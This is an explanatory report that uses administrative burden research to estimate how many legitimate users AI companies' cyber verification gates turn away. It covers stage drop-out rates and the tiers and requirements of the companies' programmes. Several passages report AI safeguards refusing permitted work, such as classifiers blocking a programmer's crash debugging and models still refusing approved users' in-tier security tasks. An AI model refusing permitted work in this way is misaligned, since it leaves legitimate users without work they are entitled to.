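# How many legitimate users AI verification gates turn away: estimates from administrative burden research

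## What administrative burden research measures

An AI verification gate is a requirement that people prove who they are, where they work or what they intend to do before an AI company unlocks a capability for them. The gate is meant to stop misuse, but it also keeps out some legitimate users, meaning people whose intended use the company's rules allow. Some never hear of the procedure, some lack the right document, and some start and give up. Governments have long had the same problem with welfare benefits, tax credits and health insurance, where applicants must show that they qualify and many who do qualify receive nothing. Administrative burden research is the study of the burdens such procedures place on people and how many people they keep away.

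AI companies verify users because a defender and an attacker can send the same request. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in server software and write code that exploits it may be the engineer who maintains that software or a thief who wants to break into it. Verification gives the company evidence about the person that the request does not contain, which can help it serve the engineer without also helping the thief.

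### Three kinds of cost

*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) sets out the standard framework. It starts from an earlier definition of burden as a person's experience of a policy as onerous, and divides that experience into learning, compliance and psychological costs.

Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a program or service exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. The Earned Income Tax Credit is a large, well-known American wage subsidy for low-income workers. Even so, surveys that Moynihan and colleagues cite found that 43% of eligible people had not heard of it and 33% wrongly believed they did not qualify. An AI user faces a learning cost when a model refuses to answer a security question and there is no notice on the page that a verified account would get an answer.

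Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees, travel and waiting. To get the same tax credit, a worker must file a tax return even if they owe no tax, and *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19* (Herd and Moynihan, 2020) reports that about 57% of claimants used a tax preparer. An AI verification gate might require a biologist at a four-person start-up to produce a letter from an institution, a company registration and a project description.

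Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of autonomy. Some people who qualify for food stamps do not want other shoppers to see them pay that way. A freelance penetration tester, whom clients hire to attack their systems and report weaknesses, might feel something similar when a company asks for a passport and a face scan before it will discuss the tester's ordinary work. When benefit offices made a comparable demand by fingerprinting food stamp applicants, a smaller share completed an application.

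Of the three kinds of cost, Moynihan and colleagues judge the evidence strongest for compliance costs and weaker for psychological ones. In one field experiment, letters meant to remove the stigma of claiming the tax credit did not increase claims. But they point out that hardly anyone has run an experiment on procedures that add a psychological cost rather than remove one, such as drug tests for claimants. A face scan is also a procedure of this kind. They also warn that studies of paperwork often cannot separate the effort of complying from the unpleasantness of it, so anyone who takes a drop-out figure from such a study and adds a further allowance for unease may count the same people twice.

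Small demands can have large effects even when they take only minutes. People put off effort even when it would bring them a large gain later, and they tend to stay with whatever they already have. Sunstein (2019), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, cites a study of a service for parents in which about 8% took part after sign-up was simplified, compared with 96% when enrolment was automatic. He adds that most such changes have much smaller effects.

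### Burden, sludge and ordeal

The term "sludge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler. In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), he uses it to mean "nudging for evil", or arranging choices so that people find it harder to decide well. Sunstein credits Thaler with the word but uses it more narrowly, for friction that people meet when they want to go in one direction or another, and he allows that some sludge is worth having. Newall, in *What is sludge?* (2022), objects that this leaves out part of Thaler's idea, since Thaler's own examples included a Ponzi scheme, which has little to do with friction. The useful sense for verification gates is close to Sunstein's. It covers friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want or are entitled to, whether or not there is a good reason for it.

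The term "ordeal" is older. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) used it in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* for "deadweight costs to qualify for a transfer", such as a queue, a journey or a tedious form. The theory is that people with little need will not bother with them.

A single passport upload can involve sludge, burden and an ordeal. The awkward upload page is sludge, and the time it takes and the unease it causes are the burden. The upload is also an ordeal in the 1982 sense if the company relies on the nuisance to send casual users away. If the company needs the passport only to check a name, the nuisance doesn't help it, but some users will still leave because of it. A gate can have all these features without being wrong. Moynihan and colleagues say that burdens often serve legitimate purposes, which is one way they distinguish the idea from "red tape", a term scholars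 usually keep for rules without a purpose.

### Take-up and the two errors

Take-up is the share of people entitled to a benefit who receive it. Moynihan and colleagues put it near 100% for Social Security pensions and Medicare, the American health insurance for older people. Take-up is much lower in programmes restricted to people on low incomes, which must separate the eligible from the ineligible. The table compares Moynihan and colleagues' figures with those from Herd and Moynihan's 2025 review, as reported in the Healthcare Economist blog post *Why don't more people take up public services for which they are eligible?*

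| US programme | Moynihan and colleagues, 2014 | Herd and Moynihan's review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP (food stamps) | about two-thirds | 82% |
| Medicaid (health insurance) | 50–70% | 50% of adults, 65% of children |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | 75% | 77% |
| TANF (cash welfare) | 42–52% | 28% |

These numbers are less certain than they look, because an agency knows how many people it pays but not how many are eligible, which researchers have to estimate separately. *Why Do Eligible Individuals Fail to Enrol in Government Social Benefits?* (Tres Vilanova, 2024) describes the weaknesses of each data source. General household surveys seldom include the exact questions that decide eligibility, and they under-represent the very poor. Purpose-built surveys are expensive and rely on self-reports. Administrative records are accurate about recipients but often contain nothing on eligible people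 who never applied. For the cash programme that preceded TANF, estimates from four studies of the share of eligible people who went without ranged from 10% to 55%.

The figure also depends on how researchers define non-take-up. Some count only eligible people who never apply (primary non-take-up), while others also include those who apply and are wrongly rejected (secondary non-take-up). An AI company is in much the same position as a benefit agency. Its logs record who began verification and who finished, but there is no list of the legitimate users who saw the request and closed the page.

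A procedure that decides who qualifies can make exclusion errors, which leave out people who qualify, and inclusion errors, which let in people who do not. The counts below are invented and describe 10,000 people who would all use an AI capability if it had no gate.

| | Gets access | Does not get access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user | 6,650 | 2,850 (exclusion errors) | 9,500 |
| Not a legitimate user | 50 (inclusion errors) | 450 | 500 |
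| Total | 6,700 | 3,300 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,500 legitimate users who would use the capability without the gate, 2,850 do not get it with the gate, a loss rate of 30%. The gate stops nine in ten of the people it is meant to stop, but 86% of those left without access are legitimate because legitimate users were so numerous to begin with. The company has records of the 6,700 people who get access, but it cannot tell how many of the 3,300 who don't are legitimate.

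Governments tend to track payments to ineligible people but overlook eligible people who receive nothing. Herd and Moynihan noted in 2020 that American states had to report the first error but had no systematic duty to report the second. In SNAP, the overpayment rate was 5 to 6%, while about 20% of eligible people received no benefits.

Deciding how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid the other is a matter of judgement. Sunstein says that if only the number of errors counts, automatic enrolment that brings in 500,000 eligible people is worth it even if it also brings in 499,999 ineligible ones. He grants that others would disagree because they regard any payment outside the rules as a serious wrong. He argues against the strictest version of that view by imagining a hundred ineligible recipients who very nearly qualify. That assumption fits a family slightly above an income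 limit but not someone planning an attack, and a single inclusion error at an AI gate could do more harm than a great many wrongful benefit payments.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Low take-up can have causes other than paperwork. In a survey of eligible people not receiving food stamps, 40% stressed the paperwork and 37% said it was hard to find time to apply. But 27% of likely eligible non-recipients said they would not apply at all, many because they did not want to depend on the government, and other research found that about half of eligible non-participants believed they did not qualify. Tres Vilanova finds that take-up depends mainly on the size and duration of a benefit, so some people do not apply because the benefit is too small or too short.

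The same holds for AI. Suppose that of 1,000 legitimate users in some profession, 700 would use a capability with no gate and 500 use it with one. The loss rate is 200 out of 700, about 29%, even though half the profession isn't using the capability, because 300 people wouldn't have used it anyway. Measuring the loss requires estimating how many people would have used the capability without the gate, and studies differ mostly in how well they do that.

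In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to different procedures. The groups then differ only by chance and by the procedure, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the procedure caused the difference. Moynihan and colleagues describe a trial in which high-achieving students from low-income families received a packet about suitable colleges and their real cost, with a voucher for free applications. These students were 46% more likely than the control group to attend a selective college. Because the packet combined information with a fee waiver, the trial shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed.

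A natural experiment compares people whose rules changed with people whose rules did not, where the reason for the difference is unrelated to the people themselves. Researchers have used this method to study new proof-of-income requirements and found that participation fell among people who remained eligible. The result depends on the assumption that participation would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups.

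The weakest design is the before-and-after count. Take-up of American cash welfare was between 77% and 86% before the reforms of the 1990s and between 42% and 52% afterwards. Both the procedures and the conditions attached to the money became more demanding in those years, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the fall each caused. An AI company has the same problem if it compares usage in the months before and after adding a verification gate, but also released a new model or changed its prices in between.

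Researchers can also underestimate the effect of paperwork. When a state stops limiting how much applicants may own, it no longer needs documents about their savings. Researchers will usually credit the rise in enrolment to the wider eligibility, but Moynihan and colleagues point out that some of it probably comes from the shorter form.

### The overall finding and the main dispute

Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, conclude that burdens can substantially limit people's access to services they want and have a legal right to, and that those with the fewest resources and greatest needs may struggle most. Moynihan and Hybschmann (2025), in *Reducing Administrative Burdens*, give an estimate of $140 billion a year in unclaimed American benefits, though for the reasons above, paperwork does not account for all of that. Herd and Moynihan (2023), in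 *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality*, found that over three decades average burdens had fallen in most American programmes for people on low incomes, while people's experiences had grown more varied.

Tres Vilanova more cautiously calls the evidence inconclusive on the significance, size and even direction of the factors that hold back take-up. The two reviews can still be reconciled. There is good evidence that added demands reduce participation, but existing studies can't establish how large the reduction will be for a new procedure and a new population. An estimate for an AI gate should therefore be a range.

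The main dispute is over who drops out. Eyal and Herlitz illustrate the case for ordeals with two eligible people, one who would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and one who would gain 10. An ordeal that reduces an applicant's wellbeing by 11 units deters the second person, while the first still applies and gains 89 units overall. Moynihan, in *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, replies that getting through a procedure takes health, education, time and a reliable internet connection, which the people in greatest need are the least likely to have. He quotes Herd, Hoynes and colleagues' *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (2023) on health insurance, where hassle tends to deter the young and healthy people whom an insurance pool needs to balance its costs.

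The harm behind a count of lost users depends on why they left. The 2,850 people in the invented table may have left because the capability mattered little to them, in which case the harm is smaller than it looks from the count. But if they left because no institution would write them a letter, some of them may have needed the capability badly.

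## Define the legitimate users and list where a gate can lose them

The loss rate covers all legitimate users who would use a capability if there were no gate, so an estimate has to start from that group, not from the people who apply.

### Who belongs in the starting count

The starting count of legitimate users depends on which capability the estimate covers. According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, people can use its generally available Claude models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts without verification. Beyond that, the safeguards on those models "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The count should therefore include a security engineer who needs to test whether a reported flaw is exploitable, but not a web developer who only wants a review of her own code.

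The count should also include people whom the safeguards stop by mistake. Van de Meer (2026) describes hitting the security block several times while tracing a software crash, in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, a post on his German-language technology blog. He explains that Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that check each request, also scan files and search results that the model reads. A programmer can therefore trigger a block without typing anything about hacking, and may not know that a programme for security professionals could help.

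Some people can get what they need without passing the gate. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product that runs a powerful model on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never prompts that model directly. This may be enough for someone who wants patches, but it doesn't help a tester who has to write a working exploit. Defining the capability as a task is therefore safer than defining it as access to a particular model.

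Other organisations wouldn't use the capability even if it were open to everyone, so they don't belong in the starting count. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) notes that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run advanced security models themselves, and proposes reaching them through security vendors and other intermediaries.

Whether a user is legitimate depends on what they intend to do, not on whether they meet the gate's entry rules. For example, bug bounty hunters look for flaws in companies' software and report them for a reward. Anthropic allows this work, but the tier that covers writing exploits accepts only organisations. A bug bounty hunter who works alone and needs to write an exploit is therefore a legitimate user whom the gate turns away. If we counted only users who meet the entry rules, a company could lower its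 measured loss rate just by making those rules stricter.

Rules about use are different because they determine who counts as a legitimate user. Anthropic lets approved security firms apply to use its models on work for clients. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits its programme to a team's own internal work and excludes security services for outside customers. A consultant doing lawful work for clients could therefore be a legitimate user at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. An analyst comparing the two companies should report such people separately, or the company with the narrower rules will look better than it should.

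### Multiplying the stage pass rates

A user has to get through several stages, and the stage pass rate is the share of legitimate users reaching a stage who get past it. If the pass rates are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

loss rate = 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

The table applies this to 10,000 legitimate users who would all use the capability with no gate. The pass rates are invented.

| Stage | Users who reach it | Stage pass rate | Users who get past it |
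|---|---|---|---|
| Hear of the programme | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Have the required documents and plan | 8,000 | 90% | 7,200 |
| Apply | 7,200 | 75% | 5,400 |
| Get approval | 5,400 | 95% | 5,130 |
| Get the capability working | 5,130 | 90% | 4,617 |

The company approves 95% of its legitimate applicants, yet the loss rate is 54%. Rejections account for only 270 of the 5,383 lost users. If the company approved all 270, the loss rate would still be 51%, because most of the loss happens before users apply.

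Each stage's pass rate must be measured among the people who reach that stage. Suppose that out of 1,000 legitimate users, 300 would never apply and 200 have no acceptable photo ID. Multiplying 70% by 80% leaves 560 users, a loss of 44%, but this is correct only if people without ID are equally common among those who would apply and those who wouldn't. If 150 of the 200 would never have applied, the ID rule removes only 50 of the 700 applicants, so the pass rate for the ID stage is 93% and the total loss is 35%. If all 200 would have applied, the pass rate is 71% and the total loss is 50%.

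For the same reason, improving one stage may help less than the formula suggests. People who apply only after a reminder may be less likely to have their documents ready than people who apply without one.

The approval rate also depends on whether a company counts people or applications. Suppose 100 legitimate users apply and 80 succeed. Of the other 20, 15 apply again and 10 of them succeed. The company has approved 78% of applications (90 of 115) but 90% of people.

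When organisations apply, counting applications can also understate the loss. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in its middle tier, so if a company with 100 penetration testers gets approval, Anthropic records one successful application while at least 25 people still have no access. Rejecting any attackers who apply lowers the overall approval rate without adding to the number of legitimate users lost.

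### Nine points at which users drop out

A legitimate user can fail to get a capability in any of these ways:

1. The user never hears of the programme and takes the refusal as final.
2. The user knows about the programme but doesn't apply.
3. The user lacks a required document, device or subscription plan.
4. The identity check rejects a real person with a genuine document (a false rejection).
5. A reviewer decides that the user's work or evidence doesn't qualify (a refusal on the merits).
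6. The decision takes so long that the user gives up or no longer needs the capability.
7. The company approves the user, but nobody switches the access on.
8. The user has access for a while and then loses it.
9. The user has access, but the model still blocks legitimate requests.

People can gain or lose access over time, so a loss rate needs to state how long after the first block it was measured. A user who waits three weeks for approval counts as lost at 14 days but not at 30. Another user may have access at 30 days and lose it within six months.

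The model may still block approved users to varying degrees. If it refuses an approved tester one legitimate task in ten, counting that person as fully lost would be misleading, as would ignoring the problem. One solution is to count a user as lost only if the model blocks most of the tasks for which they sought access, and to report the share of blocked tasks separately.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

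Anthropic introduced its current rules on 6 October 2026. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that the rules combined an earlier verification programme with Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations had been using the company's Mythos models. The combined programme has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
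|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Plans | Any paid plan, or the API | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
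| Review target | Two days | Two weeks | None |

(The API is the interface through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model.)

People can learn about the programme when the model refuses a request. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes asking Claude to explain a piece of malware and getting a refusal that linked to the programme. The notice that van de Meer received in September told him that an older model was answering instead and linked to a help page, but it didn't name the programme. A user who accepts the older model's answer may never learn that there was a programme to apply for.

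Van de Meer found that the programme is free, though users on Claude's Free plan can't join. In an organisation, only an owner or administrator may apply, so an engineer who needs access has to persuade one of them to do it. Approval also covers only one account. It doesn't carry over between a company's Claude account and its account on Claude Console, the platform for developers, because the two count as separate organisations.

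Individuals must describe their security work and show a government photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires the physical original of the ID and rules out photocopies, temporary paper IDs and driving licences stored on a phone. Users whose check fails can try again several times and then ask for help through a form.

An organisation applying for Defense Access provides its legal name, address and registration number. It must also confirm that its staff use multi-factor authentication (signing in with something beyond a password) and that, at least every seven days, it replaces its API keys, the secret codes that identify its software to the model.

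These requirements become stricter on 15 December 2026, when Defense Access will start requiring a phishing-resistant sign-in method, such as a physical security key, and stop allowing long-lived API keys. On Claude Console, it won't allow API keys at all. A security team whose scripts still use a key it replaces every week will lose access there until it updates the scripts. Anthropic recommends switching to a system that issues temporary credentials to software after checking where the software is running.

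Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant sign-in, background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. The other evidence depends on the applicant.

| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| Company's own red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for 12 months; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; and either testers' certifications, public work or a redacted test report |
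| Government red team | The same, without the proof of a security programme |
| Testing firm | One of: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of the incident-response forum FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or an accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those | All of: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted work sample or client reference from the past 12 months |

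A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Critical infrastructure operators must also provide their sector registry listing. Meeting the requirements in the table doesn't guarantee approval.

These rules exclude some legitimate users before a reviewer judges their work. For example, a certified tester might run a one-person firm and have no CVE credit, accreditation or qualifying membership. They can't use the small-firm route, because it requires two certified testers. If they apply as an individual, they can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing.

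Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

A firm that tests other companies' systems needs a further approval for each service it sells, and Anthropic aims to decide on each one in about a week. Firms can't yet apply to offer products that let their customers prompt the model.

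Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. A testing firm that applies on the first day of a two-week job will probably finish the job before it gets a decision, although it can use a lower tier in the meantime if it qualifies for one. An applicant who fails must wait seven days before applying again.

After approval, users on individual and Team plans get access automatically. On Enterprise plans, an administrator must assign the programme to a custom role, because the built-in roles don't work with it. On Claude Console, the administrator must assign it to a workspace other than the default one. Every Console administrator also takes one of the limited places in the two higher tiers. If an organisation with 75 approved users adds one more, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

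Anthropic warns that even after approval, models may refuse work that a user's tier allows. Anthropic (2026) emailed an approved organisation instructions for reporting these false positives for review, but its help page gives no figure for how often they happen.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers more advanced security testing and vulnerability research. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, although OpenAI says some have Red access as an exception.

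OpenAI lets individuals start the identity check only if they are at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and have turned on a setting called Advanced Account Security. They also need a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who is signing in. If OpenAI reported that 98% of people passed the identity check, the figure would leave out everyone who stopped because they didn't have a key.

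The key must meet a security standard called FIDO2, and a passkey saved on a phone or computer doesn't count. Two models from one manufacturer, TrustKey, are currently ineligible. Yubico sells OpenAI users a pair of keys at a discounted price of $68, according to Clauday's *OpenAI Hands Out Hardware Keys. The Trusted Access Tier Just Got Operational*. Yubico (2026) extended the offer to ten more countries in September. Users can also buy a compatible key from another company, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

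OpenAI has changed the deadline for these security measures more than once. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that individuals using the company's most capable security models would need the setting from 1 June. Biometric Update later reported a 1 September deadline for both the setting and a hardware-backed passkey, and OpenAI's current help page gives existing users until 1 October. Users who don't meet the requirement go back to standard access.

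The security setting turns off password sign-in and account recovery by email or text message, so someone who loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently. A careful user might reasonably decide that better answers to questions about security aren't worth that risk.

Some employees can't turn the setting on because it isn't available on accounts that are managed by an enterprise or linked to an email domain that an organisation has claimed. These people need their employer to apply, or an eligible account of their own.

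OpenAI's identity check includes a government ID, customer-identity checks and signals such as the condition of the user's device, according to Biometric Update. An applicant who fails can try again only if the system offers another attempt. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the result or explain the checks behind it. A false rejection may therefore be harder to correct than at Anthropic, where a user who runs out of attempts can ask staff to review the case.

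Where people live can also rule them out. Daybreak is available only in some regions, and OpenAI won't approve applicants outside them, however strong their evidence. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the security key standard, reports that OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions.

An organisation applies through an owner or administrator and may have to complete a business identity check. The company running the check emails the contact named on the form, so the application can stall if that person misses the email. For Red, an owner must contact an OpenAI account representative, and the organisation must enforce single sign-on, which makes its staff sign in through one central system.

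After OpenAI approves an organisation, the new access stays off until an owner enables it for particular users or projects. People using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, must also turn on a switch before making a request. Developers using the API need a key from an enabled project and, for some models, must select Daybreak in each request. If they don't select it, the model applies its standard safeguards, and an approved user could easily conclude that the programme doesn't work.

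Users can lose access later if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key. To get it back, they must fix the problem and repeat the identity check, with no guarantee of approval. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI also withdrew access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised and asked the users to apply again under the current rules. It didn't say how many people this affected.

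The largest remaining limit for approved individuals is which models their approval covers. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Reduced refusals on those two require Red, which individuals can't apply for. A self-employed malware analyst could therefore meet every requirement for Blue and still face the same refusals as any other user on the newest models. She counts as lost only if an older model can't do the task. OpenAI also warns that some clearly defensive requests may be blocked even on models that Blue or Red covers.

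### Biology and general access

Approval for security work doesn't extend to other sensitive subjects. Anthropic's safeguards on research biology stay in place in all three tiers, so joining the security programme wouldn't help a microbiologist whose work Claude blocks. A gate on biology capabilities would need its own starting count of legitimate users, since the people and the evidence they can provide are different.

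Some identity checks also apply outside these programmes. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic began asking some consumer users for ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Anthropic says users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks on its platform. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI announced government-ID checks for its users in April 2025. If people must pass a general check before they reach a specialist gate, the estimate needs to include that check as its first stage.

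### What the companies publish

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported in September that thousands of people across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. CyberScoop reported roughly 50 initial partners for Project Glasswing and about 150 more organisations in June. Anthropic's help page gives no enrolment figure for the Cyber Verification Program, and neither company appears to have published an approval or completion rate.

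We can't calculate a loss rate from enrolment figures alone. When 5,000 legitimate users have access, the loss rate is 50% if 10,000 would have used the capability without a gate, and 95% if 100,000 would have.

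## Estimate how many will not apply

The first legitimate users a gate turns away are those who never learn of the programme and those who know about it but never apply. A company has no record of most of these people, so an analyst has to estimate their number from research on benefits. This stage ends when a user submits an application, but someone who starts the form and stops because she has no passport should be counted only in the documents stage, to avoid counting her twice.

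### Base rates from benefit programmes

Tres Vilanova reports that about 40% of eligible people across the European Union do not receive benefits they could claim, but estimates for individual countries and programmes range from 4% to 80%. The same review cites figures showing that about 40% of eligible households in Mexico did not apply for a large cash programme, and about 20% in Uruguay did not apply for an emergency income plan. Bolivia's pension for older people has no income test, yet about 20% of those eligible do not register.

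The share who do not apply is lower among American workers who file a tax return. *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015) cites an estimate that 90% of eligible filers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. Filers claim it on a form they are already filling in, often with a tax preparer's help, but 10% still miss it.

### Trials in which people were one form away

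Bhargava and Manoli ran their trial on people who had not claimed the credit. In late 2010 the US tax agency, the IRS, wrote to 35,050 Californians who had filed a return, appeared to qualify and had not responded to a first notice. To claim the credit, they only had to complete and sign a one-page worksheet and post it in a stamped envelope. The researchers randomly varied the contents of the mailing.

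Of the people who got a short notice in large type and a short worksheet, 23% claimed, compared with 14% of those who got a denser two-page notice and a worksheet with extra questions. That is a difference of 9 percentage points, or 64%. The extra questions could not screen anyone out, because tax records already showed that every recipient met the conditions in them, but they still cut claims by 4 points. Adding the most a person might receive to the simple notice raised claims by another 8 points, or about a third, to 31%.

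Every group received some mailing, so the trial cannot show exactly how many people would have claimed without one. But claims rose soon after the letters went out, which suggests that the letters caused most of them.

Suppose 60% of legitimate users apply through an AI gate's dense form, and the company simplifies it. A sensible estimate of the new application rate is 64% to 69%. The upper figure adds the trial's gain of 9 percentage points, which is how Bhargava and Manoli project their results onto other taxpayers. The lower figure is based on the share of people who did not claim, which fell from 86% to 77% in the trial, or by about a tenth. Cutting the gate's non-applicants by a tenth, from 40% to 36%, gives an application rate of 64%. Raising the 60% by the same proportion as claims rose in the trial would give 99%, which is not credible.

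*The role of application assistance and information in college decisions* (Bettinger, Long and colleagues, 2012) tested practical help with a longer form, the federal application for student aid. The participants were low-income families having their taxes prepared by the company H&R Block. For one randomly chosen group, staff used details from the tax return to fill in much of the aid form, then helped with the remaining questions. These families also got an estimate of their aid and information about local colleges. A second group got the information without the help.

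Help with the form substantially increased applications, but information alone had no significant effect. Among final-year high school students whose parents got help, 36% completed two years of college within three years, compared with 28% of the control group. In a review covering 8,506 students, the US Department of Education judged that the trial met its evidence standards with reservations.

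Adding help to information also raised enrolment in a food stamp trial. *Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) found that 6% of people enrolled with neither, 11% with information alone and 18% with both.

### Trials in which outreach changed nothing

*Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six randomised trials in California in 2018 and 2019. State agencies, county welfare offices and a charity sent letters or text messages about the federal tax credit and California's own version. The control groups received nothing. The researchers checked tax records to see who had filed a return and who had claimed a credit.

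The researchers tested messages that gave the average credit or a personal estimate of what the household could receive. Other messages gave the address and opening hours of the nearest free tax clinic, or offered help by phone or text. The researchers also compared formal letters with informal flyers, and letters from the tax agency with letters from the charity.

None of the six trials found a significant overall effect. The estimated changes in claiming ranged from a fall of 0.13 percentage points to a rise of 0.05. The table shows two of these trials alongside the earlier results.

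| Trial | What changed | Outcome | Comparison rate | Effect in points | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and Manoli | Dense mailing replaced by a simple one | Claimed the credit | 14% | +9 | +64% |
| Bhargava and Manoli | Maximum benefit added to the simple notice | Claimed the credit | 23% | +8 | +33% |
| Bettinger and colleagues | Help with the form, plus information | Completed two years of college | 28% | +8 | +29% |
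| Linos and colleagues, 96,370 households | Any letter | Claimed the credit | 7.6% | +0.02 | +0.3% |
| Linos and colleagues, 204,285 households with no recent tax return | Any letter | Claimed the credit | 2.4% | −0.06 | −2.5% |

People did read the messages. In one trial, about 10% of those who got a text clicked the link. A text with a personal estimate of the credit drew more clicks than a basic text but did not produce more claims. Similarly, more clicks on the link in an AI company's error message may not lead to more applications.

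Linos and colleagues think the size of the next step explains most of the difference between their results and the earlier ones. Bhargava and Manoli's taxpayers had already filed a return and needed to sign a worksheet. The families at H&R Block had just assembled most of the details needed for the student-aid form. Many of the Californians Linos and colleagues tried to reach had to file a whole tax return, some for the first time in years. The messages told them where to get help, but they still had to find the clinic, gather their documents and perhaps book an appointment.

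The samples also differed in eligibility. The IRS had screened Bhargava and Manoli's sample for people who appeared to qualify, while four of the California trials used a marketing company's list with limited information on income, so some letters probably went to people who could not claim. That would shrink the measured effect, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two trials used food stamp and earnings records to identify likely eligible households and also found no detectable effect. Those two trials were smaller, though, and could not rule out a gain of about one percentage point.

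No group in California got a simpler tax return, so the argument that task size matters relies on comparing separate studies. Task size is still the most useful distinction for an AI gate. A gate that lets an individual follow a link and answer a few questions resembles the IRS worksheet. If the link instead leads to a list of certificates, staff policies and administrator approvals, the gate is closer to the tax return, and a better error message may help very little.

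### Why eligible people do not apply

Tres Vilanova describes two models from 1982 of how people decide whether to claim a benefit. In Kerr's threshold model, a person must meet six conditions in order: feeling a need, knowing about the benefit, believing she qualifies, thinking it useful, having no objection to claiming, and expecting her circumstances to stay stable. A shorter form therefore does not help someone who believes she does not qualify. In Ritchie and Matthews's trade-off model, people weigh all the drawbacks against all the benefits, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a tedious form. The trade-off model is hard to reconcile with Bhargava and Manoli's results, in which people with children who did not reply missed an average of $1,787 that they could have received by returning a signed worksheet.

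Ignorance of the tax credit cannot be the only obstacle where the next step is large, because the California messages told people about the credit and did not increase claims. It is still the simplest explanation, since many eligible people have never heard of the credit. An error message with a direct link tells blocked users that a programme exists, provided that they see it and it names the programme, so an estimate for such a gate should not add a large separate allowance for people who never hear of it. If the notice does not name the programme, like van de Meer's, many more people will fail to apply for this reason.

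People who know about a programme may still not apply because they expect to be refused. Many eligible people who did not take up food stamps, for example, believed they did not qualify. Bhargava and Manoli showed their mailings to about 2,800 people in an online survey. A longer worksheet lowered people's estimate of their chance of qualifying by 7 points, while a notice offering up to $457 raised it by 24 points.

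This may explain an odd result in the main trial. Among people with children, a notice offering up to $3,043 raised claims by 13 points, while notices offering more than $5,000 raised them by only 4 to 6 points. Bhargava and Manoli suggest that people who saw a large sum may have assumed that if it were meant for them, they would already have heard of it.

A blocked AI user has a stronger reason to expect refusal, because the company has just refused her. If the message says only that her request may break the rules, she could reasonably conclude that an application would fail too. A direct link to the form does not correct that belief unless the message also says that people doing her kind of work can qualify.

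When a form is short, the time it takes matters less than one might expect. In the online survey, the median guess for completing the worksheet was 15 minutes. Telling taxpayers that it would take less than 10 minutes, or less than 60, did not increase claims and may have reduced them slightly. The longer worksheet probably put people off by making them doubt that they qualified, since survey respondents did not rate it as more complex. Effort matters more on a longer form, where Bettinger and colleagues found that help worked but information alone did not. At an AI gate, a link to the form saves users from searching for it, but they still have to do all the work of filling it in.

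Inattention is harder to separate from ignorance. The dense second mailing closely resembled the notice people had ignored months earlier, yet 14% of its recipients claimed. Some of them may have forgotten the first notice, never opened it or not believed it. Printing "good news" on the envelope made no difference, and 85% of survey respondents said they would open mail from the IRS, so unopened letters are probably a small part of the problem.

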